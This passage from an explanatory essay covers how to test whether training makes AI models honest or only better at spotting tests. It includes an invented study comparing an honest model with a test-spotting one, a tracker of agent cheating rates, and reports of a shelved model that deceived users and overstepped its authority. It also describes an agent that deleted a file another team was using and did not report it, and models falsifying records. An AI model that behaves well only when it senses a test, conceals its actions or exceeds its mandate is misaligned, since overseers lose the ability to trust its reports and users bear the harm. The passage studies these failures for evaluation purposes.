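6. Realistic cases, preferably from actual use. OpenAI's test for deception in production starts from anonymised ChatGPT conversations in which models tend to deceive. The model under test writes a new final reply, and a second model examines its reasoning for deception. A real conversation gives the model fewer clues that it is in a test, although this method covers chat better than long tasks with tools.

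7. Judges unlike the model that wrote the training data. A model may prefer responses in its own style, or overlook faults that it shares with the trained model. Anthropic repeated a smaller version of its audit of Sonnet 4.5 with auditors and judges from three developers. Sonnet 4.5 still did best, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.

These checks don't replace measuring awareness directly. OpenAI's midtraining study used most of them, but OpenAI acknowledges that it did not control for awareness.

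We can now return to the invented study, where falsification fell from 20% to 1%. Three of the checks wouldn't distinguish the honest model from the test-spotting one. Suppose that a baseline trained on unrelated chats still falsifies records in 18% of runs, that both trained models say they would never do it, and that a judge from another company agrees with the original scores. These results show that the data caused the fall and that the scoring was sound, but both models would pass. The other checks might give these results:

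| Test | Before training | Honest model | Test-spotting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original staged test | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Same temptation in another industry | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| Outsiders' private tasks, new temptations | 15% | 4% | 14% |
| Original test after RL on coding | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| Final replies in real conversations | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Original test, awareness suppressed | 25% | 1% | 25% |

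On the outsiders' tasks, the transfer ratio is 11 ÷ 19, or about 0.58, for the honest model and 1 ÷ 19, or about 0.05, for the other. The two models differ little when only the industry changes, because the scenario still looks like the ones in training. A developer who ran only that test could easily release the wrong model.

Real results will usually fall between these columns, as Sonnet 4.5's did. The tests also need many runs. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 3%.

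### How current models behave

Released models differ widely in independent tests. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. In one scenario, an agent must free up space in a shared store of software files. Faisal describes an agent that deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

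| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, but the smaller differences are uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate may not differ from those of the models closest to it. A low rate may still understate the problem, because the tasks are staged and a model might recognise some of them. Monitors can also miss cases, so AISI, which used a model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

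A model's conduct can also get worse from one version to the next. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and had described as state-of-the-art in software engineering, science and several other areas. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within its authority and of reporting what it had done. At least in this case, the model didn't behave well enough in tests to hide the problem.

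We can't tell from the tracker or the shelved model how well synthetic conduct data works. The models in the table differ in size, pretraining, RL tasks and safety training. Even models from the same company vary widely. If Anthropic kept using the methods it adopted with Opus 4.5, then both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had such training. In that case, something else must explain why one cheated in 14.1% of runs and the other in 4.1%. RL that accidentally rewards cheating could outweigh the effect of good conduct data, and better-designed RL could make mediocre data look effective.

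The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra has the same limitation, because a bad result on a finished model doesn't show which stage of training caused it. To isolate the effect of synthetic data, a developer would have to train two copies of the model identically except for that data, then run the seven checks on both.
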